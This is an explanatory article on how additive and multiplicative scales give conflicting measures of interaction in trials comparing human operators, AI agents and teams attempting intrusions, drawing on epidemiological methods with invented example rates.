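# Additive and multiplicative scales for human-agent interaction in intrusion trials

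## What a human-agent hacking trial compares

A human-agent hacking trial measures how often attackers break into test computer systems with and without help from artificial intelligence (AI). The human attacker is called the operator. The AI system is called an agent because it plans the steps of an attack and carries them out with software tools, whereas a chatbot would only give advice. The operator and the agent can each attack alone, or they can work as a team, with the operator directing the agent. Governments and AI developers want these measurements to learn how much AI adds to what attackers can already do.

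People often ask of such a trial whether the team does better than they would expect from the human and the agent separately. The answer can depend on whether one subtracts success rates or divides them, since the same results can give a yes by one method and a no by the other. Epidemiologists have argued over which method to use since the 1970s, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

The full design has four conditions: operator only, agent only, both, and neither. *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Kahan, Hall and colleagues, 2023), a reporting standard for medical research, describes the clinical version. Researchers randomly assign each patient to get treatment A or not and, separately, to get treatment B or not, which produces four groups. The SEAFOOD trial, a worked example in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial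 randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025), tested an omega-3 fatty acid and aspirin against growths in the bowel, and its "neither" group took two placebos. In a hacking trial, the operator and the agent replace the two treatments.

### Rates, odds and effects

The outcome, intrusion success, is binary. An attack succeeds if it compromises the target, as the trial's designers defined compromise beforehand, and an attack that gets most of the way counts as a failure. The success rate in a condition is the number of targets compromised divided by the number attacked. Its symbol is p followed by two digits, the first for the operator and the second for the agent, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. For example, p10 is the success rate of an operator without an agent.

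Suppose a trial sets aside 100 targets for each condition, and in the "neither" condition a scanner runs a fixed script against them with no person or AI directing it. The results in the table are invented, use round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and serve as the example throughout.

| Condition | Symbol | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (scripted scanner) | p00 | 5% | 5/95 = 0.053 |
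| Operator only | p10 | 30% | 30/70 = 0.43 |
| Agent only | p01 | 40% | 40/60 = 0.67 |
| Both (the team) | p11 | 75% | 75/25 = 3 |

Odds are successes divided by failures. When success is rare, the odds nearly equal the success rate, as in the scanner's row (0.053 against 0.05). When success is common, the odds are much higher than the rate, so the team's rate of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3.

An effect is a comparison between two conditions. There are four usual ways to express the effect of the agent alone, counted from the scanner:

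- The risk difference is one rate minus the other: 40% − 5% = 35 percentage points.
- The risk ratio is one rate divided by the other: 40% / 5% = 8.
- The odds ratio is one odds divided by the other: 0.667 / 0.0526 = 12.7.
- The failure ratio is one failure rate divided by the other: 60% / 95% = 0.63.

The term "risk" comes from medicine, where the event is usually unwelcome, but here it means the probability of success. All four numbers come from the same 45 compromised machines out of 200. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviews, call the risk ratio and the odds ratio equally valid, but they warn that readers often mistake the odds ratio for the risk ratio. Here, success is 8 times as likely, although the odds ratio is 12.7. The gap between the two ratios grows as success becomes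 more common.

Studies of AI and hacking already use more than one of these measures. They usually call the increase in success that access to AI gives an attacker "uplift". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as a ratio, the expected probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial by the research organisation RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute, gives uplift in percentage points. In the example, gaining an agent raises an operator's chance of success from 30% to 75%, an uplift of 2.5 times or 45 points. An attacker who went from 1% to 2.5% would have the same ratio but a difference of only 1.5 points.

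### Interaction, and the other meaning of synergy

An operator and an agent interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. The team's result then differs from the result expected from their separate effects. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) point out in *Interaction in Theory and in Practice* that this idea is simple, but computing an interaction requires defining both "effect" and "expected".

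Differences give the easiest definition to follow. The scanner compromises 5% of targets. The operator adds 25 points to that and the agent adds 35, so if the two additions simply pile up, the team should reach 5 + 25 + 35 = 65%. That figure is the no-interaction benchmark on the additive scale. The team in fact reaches 75%, which is 10 points more. The surplus has a name, the interaction contrast, and a one-line formula:

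p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 = 75 − 30 − 40 + 5 = 10 points

The last term adds the scanner's 5% back once, because both single rates include it and subtracting them removes it twice. An interaction contrast of zero would mean no interaction on this scale. The benchmark is different on the ratio scale, and the same team falls short of it.

Researchers often call a result above a benchmark synergy, but they use different benchmarks. Research on human-AI collaboration mostly compares the team with the better of its two members working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines human-AI synergy as a combined performance above both the human's and the AI's, and uses "human augmentation" for a combination that beats only the human. The invented team has synergy in this sense, at 75% against the agent's 40%.

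Beating the better member is the easier of the two tests. Whenever operator and agent each do better than the scanner, the additive benchmark lies above the better member's rate, and so do the benchmarks that ratios produce. A team that succeeded 50% of the time would beat the agent by 10 points but fall 15 points short of the 65% that addition predicts. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a real experiment on identifying birds in pictures, in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. The pair beat its better member. But 90 − 81 − 73 is −64, so the interaction contrast could be positive only if some "neither" condition, such as random guessing, had been right more than 64% of the time. The experiment, like most studies in this field, had no such condition, and the contrast can't be computed without one.

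Which test matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing between a hacker, an agent and the two together needs to know whether the pair beats its better member, since otherwise pairing them is not worthwhile. An evaluator who has tested hackers and agents separately, and wants to predict how they will perform together, needs to know how their effects interact.

On average, combinations do poorly on the easier test. The 2024 analysis pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments using Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the spread of the scores. Combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of the better member. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using an automated pipeline and 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better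 member in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone.

This may not carry over well to intrusion. About 85% of the comparisons in the 2024 analysis came from tasks with a fixed set of options, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Directing an agent through a long attack is a different kind of task. The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that a person and an AI can do together but neither can do alone, and a hacking trial may well include targets that only the team can compromise. Still, the example's invented figures should not be read as a forecast. Its agent is stronger than its operator, and in the 2024 data combinations did worst in that situation, scoring 0.54 below the AI alone. When the person was stronger, combinations scored 0.46 above the person alone.

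### What "neither" means

All the effects in the example are measured against the scanner's 5%, so the scanner is the reference condition. Choosing this condition takes more thought in a hacking trial than in a medical one. Patients who get neither treatment still fall ill or recover. In the lung cancer data that VanderWeele and Knol's *A Tutorial on Interaction* uses as its main illustration, people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos still had a risk of about 11 in 10,000. But a test machine that nobody attacks does not get compromised, so if "neither" means no attack, p00 is zero by construction, however large the trial.

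When p00 is zero, the agent's risk ratio is undefined because it would be 40% divided by zero, and so is the odds ratio. Differences can still be calculated, and the interaction contrast reduces to p11 − p10 − p01, or 75 − 30 − 40 = 5 points with the example's other three rates.

Statisticians usually handle zeros by adding half a case to every cell of the table of successes and failures, as Higgins and colleagues describe. This suits a zero that arose by chance in a small sample, but when the zero follows from the definition, the resulting risk ratio is meaningless because it depends on the size of the trial. With 100 targets per condition, the agent's 40 successes become 40.5 and the reference's 0 becomes 0.5, for a risk ratio of 81. With 1,000 targets per condition and the same 40% success rate, the ratio is 801, even though the agent is no better.

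A scripted scanner or a basic set of tools avoids the trouble by giving the reference condition some successes of its own. The effects then measure what a person or an AI adds to a routine automated attack, rather than what they achieve from nothing. That may well be more useful to know, but the effects now depend on how good the routine attack is. Suppose that a stronger toolset compromised 20% of targets by itself and the other three rates stayed the same. The operator's effect would shrink from 25 points to 10, while the interaction contrast would grow from 10 points to 25, because it rises point for point with p00. On risk ratios, the interaction would change direction, since the team's result is below the benchmark with a 5% reference but above it once the reference passes 16%. An interaction figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the trial's report describes exactly what ran in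 the "neither" condition.

The scanner also has to be available in the other three conditions. If operators worked without it, the step from "neither" to "operator only" would add a person and take away a tool, and the difference between the two rates would reflect both changes.

### Randomising both factors, or only one

The full design randomises both whether an operator takes part and whether an agent does for each target. Many studies cannot or do not do this, and instead recruit people who already differ in skill and randomise only access to AI within each group. The RAND trial did so with 157 participants, some novices and some with technical backgrounds. Such a trial also yields four success rates (novices without AI, novices with it, and the same for the technical group). The formula for the interaction contrast can be applied to these rates, but the result means something different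 from the result of the full design.

In *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, VanderWeele (2009) distinguishes two terms that many researchers use interchangeably. Interaction concerns the effect of carrying out two interventions together, while effect modification concerns one intervention whose effect varies between groups. His example is a drug that works better in people with a certain hair colour because that colour is associated with a gene that alters the response. Dyeing a patient's hair would not change how well the drug works. VanderWeele and Knol give a policy example, in which a housing programme for homeless adults prevents more hospital stays among those who have jobs. The programme could sensibly favour people with jobs, but finding jobs for the others might not make housing work better for them, since employment may only be a sign of better mental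 health.

Skill, like hair colour and employment, is not randomly assigned in the trial. Technical participants may also be more patient than novices or more used to working with AI tools, and either difference could change how much AI helps them. If access to AI raises novices' success more, a trial that randomised access gives a sound estimate of that gap, which is useful for learning which attackers AI strengthens most. The estimate does not show how the agent's effect would change if a novice took a course or an expert took over. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign the training or the operator, or adjust for every difference between the groups that also affects success.

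Comparing groups can also hide a real interaction. VanderWeele constructs a case in which two interventions interact but the groups show no difference, because some other trait of the groups cancels out the interaction. Exact cancellation is unlikely, as he says, but partial cancellation is enough to make a real interaction look small.

A trial that randomises AI access among people also has no agent-only condition, so it cannot show whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two working alone. RAND later ran AI agents on the same challenges with very little human guidance (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The models were newer and worked as agents, whereas the trial participants had used chatbots, so the contrast between the two studies reflects the change of technology as well as the absence of a human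 operator.

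## How the same four success rates give opposite answers

The example's team compromises 75% of its targets, 10 points more than the 65% that addition predicts, so the operator and the agent have a positive interaction on the difference scale. The agent's risk ratio is 8, and the operator's is 30/5 = 6. If the two effects multiplied, the team would succeed 6 × 8 = 48 times as often as the scanner, but it succeeds only 75/5 = 15 times as often. The ratio of risk ratios is 15/48, or 0.31. A value of 1 would mean no interaction, so the interaction is negative on the ratio scale.

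The interaction is also negative when measured with odds ratios. The operator alone multiplies the scanner's odds of success by 8.1 and the agent alone multiplies them by 12.7, so with no interaction the team would multiply them by 8.1 × 12.7 = 103. The team actually multiplies them by 57, so the ratio of odds ratios is 57/103 = 0.55.

Counting failures instead of successes makes the interaction positive again. The operator fails on 70% of targets and the scanner on 95%, a failure ratio of 0.74. The agent's failure ratio is 0.63. The product of the two ratios is 0.47, which predicts that the team will fail on 44% of targets, but it fails on only 25%. The team's failure ratio divided by the product is 0.57, and on this scale a value below 1 is a positive interaction, because failures are rarer than predicted.

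| Scale | Operator's effect | Agent's effect | Predicted team effect | Actual team effect | No-interaction benchmark | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | +25 points | +35 points | +60 points | +70 points | 65% | +10 points (positive) |
| Risk ratio | 6 | 8 | 48 | 15 | 240% | 0.31 (negative) |
| Odds ratio | 8.1 | 12.7 | 103 | 57 | 84% | 0.55 (negative) |
| Failure ratio | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 56% | 0.57 (positive) |

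*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines interaction by the first three measures for medical trials with the same four conditions.

Whether the agent helps the operator more than it helps the scanner also depends on the scale. The agent adds 35 percentage points to the scanner's success rate and 45 to the operator's, so it helps the operator more on the additive scale. On the multiplicative scale it helps the scanner more, because it makes the scanner's success 8 times as likely and the operator's only 2.5 times as likely. The ratio of the two, 2.5/8, is again 0.31. The agent also helps the scanner more when measured by odds, multiplying the scanner's odds of success by 12.7 and the operator's by 7.

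### The conflict band

The benchmark column shows where the scales give different answers. A team success rate between 65% and 84% would give a positive interaction on differences and a negative one on odds. The example's 75% is near the middle of this range. Between 56% and 65%, only the failure ratio would give a positive interaction. Above 84%, differences, odds and the failure ratio would all give a positive one.

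The interaction would still be negative on the risk-ratio scale, because the benchmark is 240% and no team can succeed more than 100% of the time. Even a perfect team would have a ratio of risk ratios of only 20/48 = 0.42. The success rates in the other three conditions therefore guarantee a negative interaction on this scale, whatever the team's success rate.

The same conflict arises in medicine. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, describe an invented disease with a risk of 4% for people exposed to neither of two factors, 8% for those exposed to only the first and 12% for those exposed to only the second. The expected risk for people exposed to both is 16% if the effects add and 24% if they multiply. The review uses a combined risk of 20% to illustrate both synergism and antagonism, and both labels are correct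 because 20% is above the additive prediction and below the multiplicative one.

In VanderWeele and Knol's real data on lung cancer, the risk was 0.11% with neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.5% with both. The interaction contrast is +3.0 points and the ratio of risk ratios is 0.78. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, discuss another study of the same two exposures, in which smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2 and the two together by 43.1. The expected joint figure is 30.9 if the excess risks add and 221 if the relative risks multiply. The shortfall from 221 was statistically significant but the excess over 30.9 was not, so the data can be described as showing no interaction on the additive scale or a negative interaction on the multiplicative scale. They conclude that choosing between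 these descriptions requires outside knowledge, which is rarely available.

Odds ratios give almost the same answer as risk ratios in the VanderWeele and Knol data (0.80 against 0.78) because lung cancer is rare. The example's success rates run from 5% to 75%, a range wide enough that all four benchmarks differ.

### Why differences and risk ratios cannot both show no interaction

A little algebra shows how far apart the benchmarks are. Let x be the operator's effect as a difference, p10 − p00, and let y be the agent's, p01 − p00. In the example x is 0.25 and y is 0.35. Then the benchmarks are:

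- Difference: p00 + x + y
- Risk ratio: (p00 + x)(p00 + y) / p00 = p00 + x + y + xy/p00
- Failure ratio: p00 + x + y − xy/(1 − p00)

The risk-ratio benchmark equals the additive benchmark plus xy/p00. In the example, this extra term is 0.25 × 0.35 / 0.05, or 175 percentage points, which raises the benchmark from 65% to 240%. The term is large because it is divided by the scanner's 5% success rate. The failure-ratio benchmark is lower than the additive one by 0.25 × 0.35 / 0.95, or about 9 percentage points.

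Suppose now that a trial finds no interaction on either differences or risk ratios. The team's rate must then equal both benchmarks, so the extra term must be zero. That requires x or y to be zero, meaning that either the operator or the agent does no better and no worse than the scanner. If both have an effect, at least one of the two scales must therefore show an interaction. VanderWeele and Knol state this result, and *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) contains an equivalent formula for the ratio of risk ratios. In the notation used here it is

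p11 × p00 / (p10 × p01) = 1 + (p00 × contrast − xy) / (p10 × p01)

With the example's rates, the right-hand side is 1 + (0.005 − 0.0875)/0.12 = 0.31, as before.

A finding that an operator and an agent "interact" is therefore almost uninformative unless it includes a scale and a direction. Without these, as VanderWeele and Knol put it, the finding only means that both have some effect.

The extra term also limits how the two scales can conflict. When operator and agent each beat the scanner, x and y are positive, so the risk-ratio benchmark is higher than the additive one. A team above the risk-ratio benchmark is therefore above both, which means a positive interaction on risk ratios guarantees a positive one on differences. Katsoulis and Bamia (2020) prove this in *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* and extend it to any number of factors. A positive interaction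 on differences does not guarantee one on risk ratios.

### When odds and differences part

If both factors help, the odds benchmark always lies between the failure-ratio and risk-ratio benchmarks, but it can be above or below the additive one.

The odds benchmark lies between the other two because an odds ratio is a risk ratio divided by a failure ratio. The ratio of odds ratios is likewise the risk-ratio measure of interaction divided by the failure measure, which in the example gives 0.31/0.57 = 0.55. A team exactly at the failure-ratio benchmark has a failure measure of 1 and a risk-ratio measure below 1. Its ratio of odds ratios is therefore below 1, so the odds benchmark must be higher than the failure-ratio benchmark. The same reasoning for a team at the risk-ratio benchmark shows that the odds benchmark must be lower than the risk-ratio benchmark.

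The ratio of odds ratios is exactly 1 in every trial below, so the odds show no interaction. The contrast, which is based on differences, is positive, negative or zero depending on the trial.

| p00 | p10 | p01 | p11 | p00 + p11 | Interaction contrast | Ratio of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 85% | +10 points | 1 |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 115% | −10 points | 1 |

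In the first row the operator multiplies the scanner's odds by 3, the agent by 9 and the team by 27, which is exactly 3 × 9. The sum of the lowest and highest rates, p00 + p11, determines the sign of the contrast. To derive the rule, start from the definition: with no interaction on odds, the team's odds times the scanner's odds equal the operator's odds times the agent's odds. Clearing the fractions and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

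p00 × p11 × (1 − p10 − p01) = p10 × p01 × (1 − p00 − p11)

The contrast is (p00 + p11) − (p10 + p01), so the bracket on the left equals (1 − p00 − p11) plus the contrast. Substituting this and rearranging gives

contrast = (1 − p00 − p11) × (p10 × p01 − p00 × p11) / (p00 × p11)

The second bracket is positive whenever both factors help, because the odds benchmark is below the risk-ratio benchmark. The contrast therefore has the same sign as 1 − p00 − p11. It is positive when p00 + p11 is less than 1, zero when the sum equals 1, and negative when the sum is greater than 1. For the first row, the formula gives 0.15 × 0.05 / 0.075 = 0.10, which matches the 10 points in the table.

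The two scales can give different answers because multiplying the odds by a fixed number changes the success rate most in the middle of the range and least near 0% and 100%. In the first row, the agent multiplies the odds by 9 both with and without an operator. This takes the scanner from 10% to 50%, a gain of 40 points, and the operator from 25% to 75%, a gain of 50. The operator gains more because its increase is centred on 50%. In the third row, the agent again multiplies the odds by 9, but the scanner goes from 25% to 75% while the operator goes from 50% to 90%, a gain of only 40 points, because the rate changes less near 100%.

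In the middle row, operator and agent each add 30 points, and there is no interaction on either the difference or the odds scale. This does not contradict the proof above, which concerned differences and risk ratios. Without interaction on the risk-ratio scale, the team's success rate would be 125%, and the ratio of risk ratios is 0.64. A researcher who calculated only the contrast and the ratio of odds ratios would find no interaction.

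The p00 + p11 rule holds only when odds show no interaction, which is seldom exactly true in real trials. A more practical version uses only the operator's and the agent's separate rates. The two brackets in the first equation above must have the same sign, so p10 + p01 is below 1 exactly when p00 plus the odds benchmark is below 1. If the operator's and the agent's rates add up to less than 100%, as they do in the main example (70%), the odds benchmark is above the additive one, and any conflict between the two scales will be positive on differences and negative on odds. If they add up to more than 100%, the signs are reversed.

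### The reverse conflict at high success rates

Suppose the targets are easier, so that the scanner compromises 40% of them, the operator and the agent 70% each, and the team 95%. The interaction contrast is 95 − 70 − 70 + 40 = −5 points. The operator and the agent each multiply the scanner's odds by 3.5, so without interaction on the odds scale, the team would multiply them by 12.25. The team actually multiplies them by 28.5, so the ratio of odds ratios is 2.3.

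An evaluator who used differences would report that the human and the agent interfere with each other, while one who used odds would report strong synergy. The additive benchmark is 100% and the odds benchmark is 89%, so any team success rate between the two produces this conflict. A positive additive contrast is impossible here because the team would have to succeed more than 100% of the time.

A single laboratory could therefore get both kinds of conflict from the same operators and agents by changing the difficulty of the targets. On hard targets, differences in success rates would indicate synergy but odds would not, and the reverse would be true on easy targets.

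The epidemiology paper *On effect-measure modification* (2008) found that the risk ratio, odds ratio and risk difference all point the same way in 89% of cases when the four rates are random numbers between 0 and 1. The figure falls to 78% if one factor's effect is assumed to have the same direction whether or not the other is present. The paper also proves that if that effect increases risk and all four rates are below 50%, the odds ratio cannot contradict the other two measures when they agree. The rule about the sum of the single rates gives the same result, because two rates below 50% add up to less than 100%, which puts the odds benchmark between the other two.

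*Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (Shannin and Brumback, 2021) compares success ratios with failure ratios. It proves that if these two agree on the direction of an interaction, the difference and the odds ratio must agree with them. With random rates, the success and failure ratios disagree in one case out of six. They disagree only when the agent's effect has the same direction with and without an operator. Half of all random sets of rates meet that condition, so the disagreement rate among them is one in three.

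These proportions show that conflicts do not require an unusual combination of rates. They do not predict how often hacking trials will produce a conflict, because trial results are not random numbers. Both worked examples fail Shannin and Brumback's check because success ratios give a negative interaction and failure ratios give a positive one. In such cases, the interactions measured by differences and by odds can each be negative or positive, and their signs in one example are the reverse of those in the other.

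### The interaction continuum

In his lecture slides *Interaction Analysis*, VanderWeele (2023) arranges the possible team results in a single order, which he calls the interaction continuum. He holds the other three rates fixed, lowers the team's rate from its highest value, and notes the kind of interaction at each value. His example has rates of 10% with neither factor, 40% with the first alone and 20% with the second alone. If the first factor is the operator and the second is the agent, the additive benchmark is 50% and the risk-ratio benchmark is 80%.

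| Team's success rate | Differences | Risk ratios | Team compared with its members alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | Positive | Positive | Better than both |
| 80% | Positive | None | Better than both |
| Between 50% and 80% | Positive | Negative | Better than both |
| 50% | None | Negative | Better than both |
| Between 40% and 50% | Negative | Negative | Better than both |
| 40% | Negative | Negative | Equal to the operator |
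| Between 20% and 40% | Negative | Negative | Worse than the operator, better than the agent |
| Below 20% | Negative | Negative | Worse than both |

The rows have the same order on every scale. With the other three rates fixed, a higher team rate means a higher interaction on differences, risk ratios and odds ratios, and fewer failures relative to the number predicted. The scales differ only in which team rate counts as no interaction. Researchers can therefore rank two ways of pairing the same operators with the same agent without choosing a scale, if the scanner and single conditions are the same for both.

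VanderWeele concludes that one can call an effect larger in one group than in another, without qualification, only if differences and ratios agree. This test is slightly too lenient for common outcomes. In his example, a team that succeeds 48% of the time has a negative interaction on differences, risk ratios and odds ratios. But its interaction is positive on failure ratios, because multiplying them predicts a failure rate of 53% and the team fails only 52% of the time. One can detect such cases by checking both success and failure ratios, the pair Shannin and Brumback use. The problem disappears for a disease that affects one person in a thousand, because the failure-ratio benchmark is then almost the same as the additive one.

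### Crossovers

At the lower end of the continuum, both scales give the same answer. In the earlier example, the scanner succeeds at 5%, the operator at 30% and the agent at 40%. If the team manages only 25%, perhaps because the operator keeps interrupting an agent that works better alone, then adding the agent raises the scanner's 5% to 40% but lowers the operator's 30% to 25%. An effect that helps in one condition and harms in the other is called a crossover, or qualitative, interaction.

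| Scale | Agent's effect without an operator | Agent's effect with an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | +35 points | −5 points |
| Risk ratio | 8 | 0.83 |
| Odds ratio | 12.7 | 0.78 |
| Failure ratio | 0.63 | 1.07 |

All four scales give a negative interaction, and so would any other scale on which a higher success rate always gets a higher score. On any such scale, 40% scores above 5%, so the agent's effect without an operator is positive, and 25% scores below 30%, so its effect with an operator is negative. The interaction is the second effect minus the first, which is always negative. By the same argument, an agent that did worse than the scanner by itself but improved an operator's results would have a positive interaction on every such scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, applies the argument to genes that raise a trait in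 one environment and lower it in another.

Berrington de González and Cox give a medical example. Among women of normal weight, those who had ever used one type of hormone replacement therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who never had. Among obese women, those who had ever used it had 0.67 times the risk. Because the two effects go in opposite directions, no choice of scale can make them equal.

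Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes it vanish. The interaction in the main example is removable. Scoring the scanner's 5% as 0, the operator's 30% as 1, the agent's 40% as 2 and the team's 75% as 3 keeps the order unchanged, and the agent then adds 2 with or without an operator. The same scoring works for any trial in which the team does better than both its members and both do better than the scanner. But these scores mean nothing outside the trial, and Berrington de González and Cox warn against removing an interaction by adopting a scale that nobody can interpret. They also advise against accepting only crossovers as real interactions. Crossovers are relatively rare, and researchers who waited for one would overlook other interactions that matter.

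The interaction is negative on every scale if each member alone beats the scanner and the team falls short of the better member, even if the team beats the other member. If the example's team reached 35%, the agent would still raise the operator's success rate by 5 points. But the operator, who improves on the scanner, would lower the agent's rate from 40% to 35%, so the operator's effect would cross over. The rule also applies to the human-AI experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, even those without a "neither" condition, wherever the combination fell short of its better member and each member alone would have beaten such a condition.

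One factor may have an effect only when the other is present, a case between ordinary interactions and crossovers. VanderWeele calls this a pure interaction and notes that it too is independent of scale. For example, an agent working alone might succeed 5% of the time, no better than the scanner, yet raise an operator's success rate from 30% to 45%. The agent's separate effect, y, is then zero, and so are the extra terms that make the benchmarks differ. All four benchmarks equal the operator's 30%, so the team's 45% is a positive interaction on every scale. When the agent's separate effect is small but not zero, the benchmarks stay close together unless the scanner's own rate is also close to 0% or 100%.

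## The case for measuring interaction in differences

When the direction of an interaction depends on the scale, as in the main example, an evaluator has to choose a scale or report more than one. Epidemiologists who prefer differences make the practical argument that differences show how many cases of disease an intervention would prevent. They also make a causal argument, which rests on more assumptions. If those assumptions hold, a positive interaction contrast proves that some people fell ill only because two causes were both present.

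### Origins of the additive position

The preference owes much to the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. In *Interaction and evolution in epidemiology*, Rothman (2004) recalls that while looking for a dissertation topic around 1970, he came across a 1965 paper on alcohol, tobacco and cancers of the mouth and throat. Alcohol and tobacco both cause mouth cancer, and people who use one are more likely to use the other. The paper dealt with that overlap but not with whether the two causes interact. In 1972 Rothman and Andrew Keller proposed that researchers measure interaction as a departure from additivity. Rothman complained that statisticians often used "interaction" to mean that a model needed an extra term, a sense that depended on the model and matched no single biological idea.

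Rothman developed the proposal in further papers in 1974 and 1976. *On the evolution of concepts of causal and preventive interdependence in epidemiology* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) traces the dispute that followed. Blot and Day asked in the title of a short 1979 paper whether synergism and interaction are equivalent, and VanderWeele and Knol cite it as an early source for the view that the additive scale is the relevant one for public health. In 1980 the *American Journal of Epidemiology* printed two replies, one by Saracci and one by Rothman, Greenland and Walker. Both replies distinguished statistical interaction, biological interaction, and the interaction that matters for public health or for one person's decision. They agreed that if the cost of a decision depends on the number of cases it causes or prevents, the interaction that matters is a departure from additive risk differences.

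Rothman, Greenland and Walker disagreed with Saracci about biology. They defined biologic interaction as "the interdependent operation of two or more causes to produce disease", without explaining "interdependent operation" in biological terms. Saracci doubted that models as simple as adding or multiplying could reflect the chain of events that leads to a disease.

By 2007 the practical argument for the additive scale was largely accepted in principle. The STROBE statement, a reporting guideline for observational studies, described a "consensus that the additive scale, which uses absolute risks, is more appropriate" for public health and clinical decisions (quoted in Thompson and Zhao, 2023, *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*). But most researchers kept using ratios. VanderWeele and Knol cite a 2009 review of 75 studies from five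 leading epidemiology journals, in which 61% assessed interaction or effect modification but only one study reported an additive measure. They attribute this to convenience, because logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, gives the ratio of odds ratios automatically, while an additive measure takes extra work in most software.

### Counting cases

VanderWeele and Knol's lung cancer data, from a 1986 study, illustrate why the choice of scale matters. The table shows the effect of asbestos on non-smokers and smokers.

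| | Risk without asbestos | Risk with asbestos | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.11% | 0.67% | 0.56 points | 6.1 |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.50% | 3.55 points | 4.7 |

Suppose a city can afford to remove asbestos from 1,000 homes, each with one occupant, and removal lowers the occupant's risk to the level without asbestos. The programme prevents 35.5 cases of lung cancer if all the occupants smoke and 5.6 if none do, so the city should start with the smokers' homes.

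The interaction contrast supports the same choice. It is the difference between the two risk differences, 3.55 − 0.56 = 2.99 percentage points, or 29.9 more cases prevented per 1,000 homes. The risk ratio is higher for non-smokers (6.1) than for smokers (4.7), so the ratio of risk ratios is 0.78. An official who followed the ratios would treat the non-smokers' homes first and prevent about a sixth as many cases. The ratios are misleading here because they multiply different starting risks. Without asbestos, a smoker already has almost nine times the risk of a non-smoker, so a smaller multiple adds many more cases.

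A ratio of exactly 1 can mislead too. VanderWeele and Knol describe a study of oral contraceptives and factor V Leiden, a mutation that raises the risk of blood clots in the veins about sevenfold. The pill multiplied the risk by about the same number in women with and without the mutation, so there was almost no interaction on the ratio scale. But because women with the mutation started from a sevenfold risk, the same multiple meant about seven times as many extra clots among them. A doctor who looked only at the ratio might conclude that the mutation doesn't matter when prescribing the pill.

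Thompson and Zhao find the same pattern in another study of asbestos and smoking, which compared 17,800 asbestos workers with 73,763 other workers. Lung cancer killed 11.3 per 100,000 workers with neither exposure, 54.6 with asbestos only, 121.1 with smoking only and 601.9 with both. The contrast is about 438 deaths per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 214 to 661. The ratio of risk ratios is 1.03, and their test detected no interaction on that scale (p = 0.96). They rebuilt the individual records from published rates and assumed that 28% of each group smoked, so the interval is less certain than it looks, but the rates do not depend on that assumption.

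The contrast is positive in all three datasets on these exposures, though it is not significant in the one that Berrington de González and Cox discuss. The ratio of risk ratios ranges from far below 1 to about 1 across the same datasets.

In a hacking trial, a compromised target corresponds to a case of disease. Suppose a defender can block the agent in 100 attacks, either all by operators or all by scanners. With the example's rates, blocking the agent prevents 45 compromises among the operators' attacks and 35 among the scanners'. The difference of 10 compromises per 100 attacks is the interaction contrast. Comparing risk ratios would make the scanners' attacks look like the better choice.

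The main condition for this argument, according to Pearce and Greenland, is that costs track the number of cases. If operators choose more valuable targets than scanners do, a count of compromised machines understates the benefit of blocking operators. The contrast also matters only when resources are limited. A city that could clear asbestos from every home would do so, whatever the interaction. The argument is about where to act first, not whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold.

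A decision-maker may not need a measure of interaction. Miettinen (1982), in *Causal and preventive interdependence*, points out that the risks under each combination of exposures are a sufficient guide to action. The city could have compared 35.5 cases with 5.6 without measuring interaction. The contrast is a convenient summary of that comparison and, unlike the ratio of risk ratios, can't reverse the answer. Ratios may be better for predicting the risks in one population from those in another, because they tend to vary less between studies.

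### Causes that work only together

The causal argument begins with a form of double counting. In an invented example by Pearce and Greenland, 35 of 1,000 people exposed to both smoking and asbestos develop lung cancer, compared with 10 if they were exposed only to smoking, 5 if only to asbestos and 1 if to neither. Removing asbestos would therefore prevent 25 cases and removing smoking would prevent 30. These add up to 55, but only 34 cases are preventable, because one of the 35 people would have been ill anyway. If neither exposure ever prevents disease and neither can substitute for the other, 21 people needed both exposures to fall ill. Removing either exposure would have prevented their illness, so the sum counts them twice. The interaction contrast is also 21, since 35 − 10 − 5 + 1 = 21.

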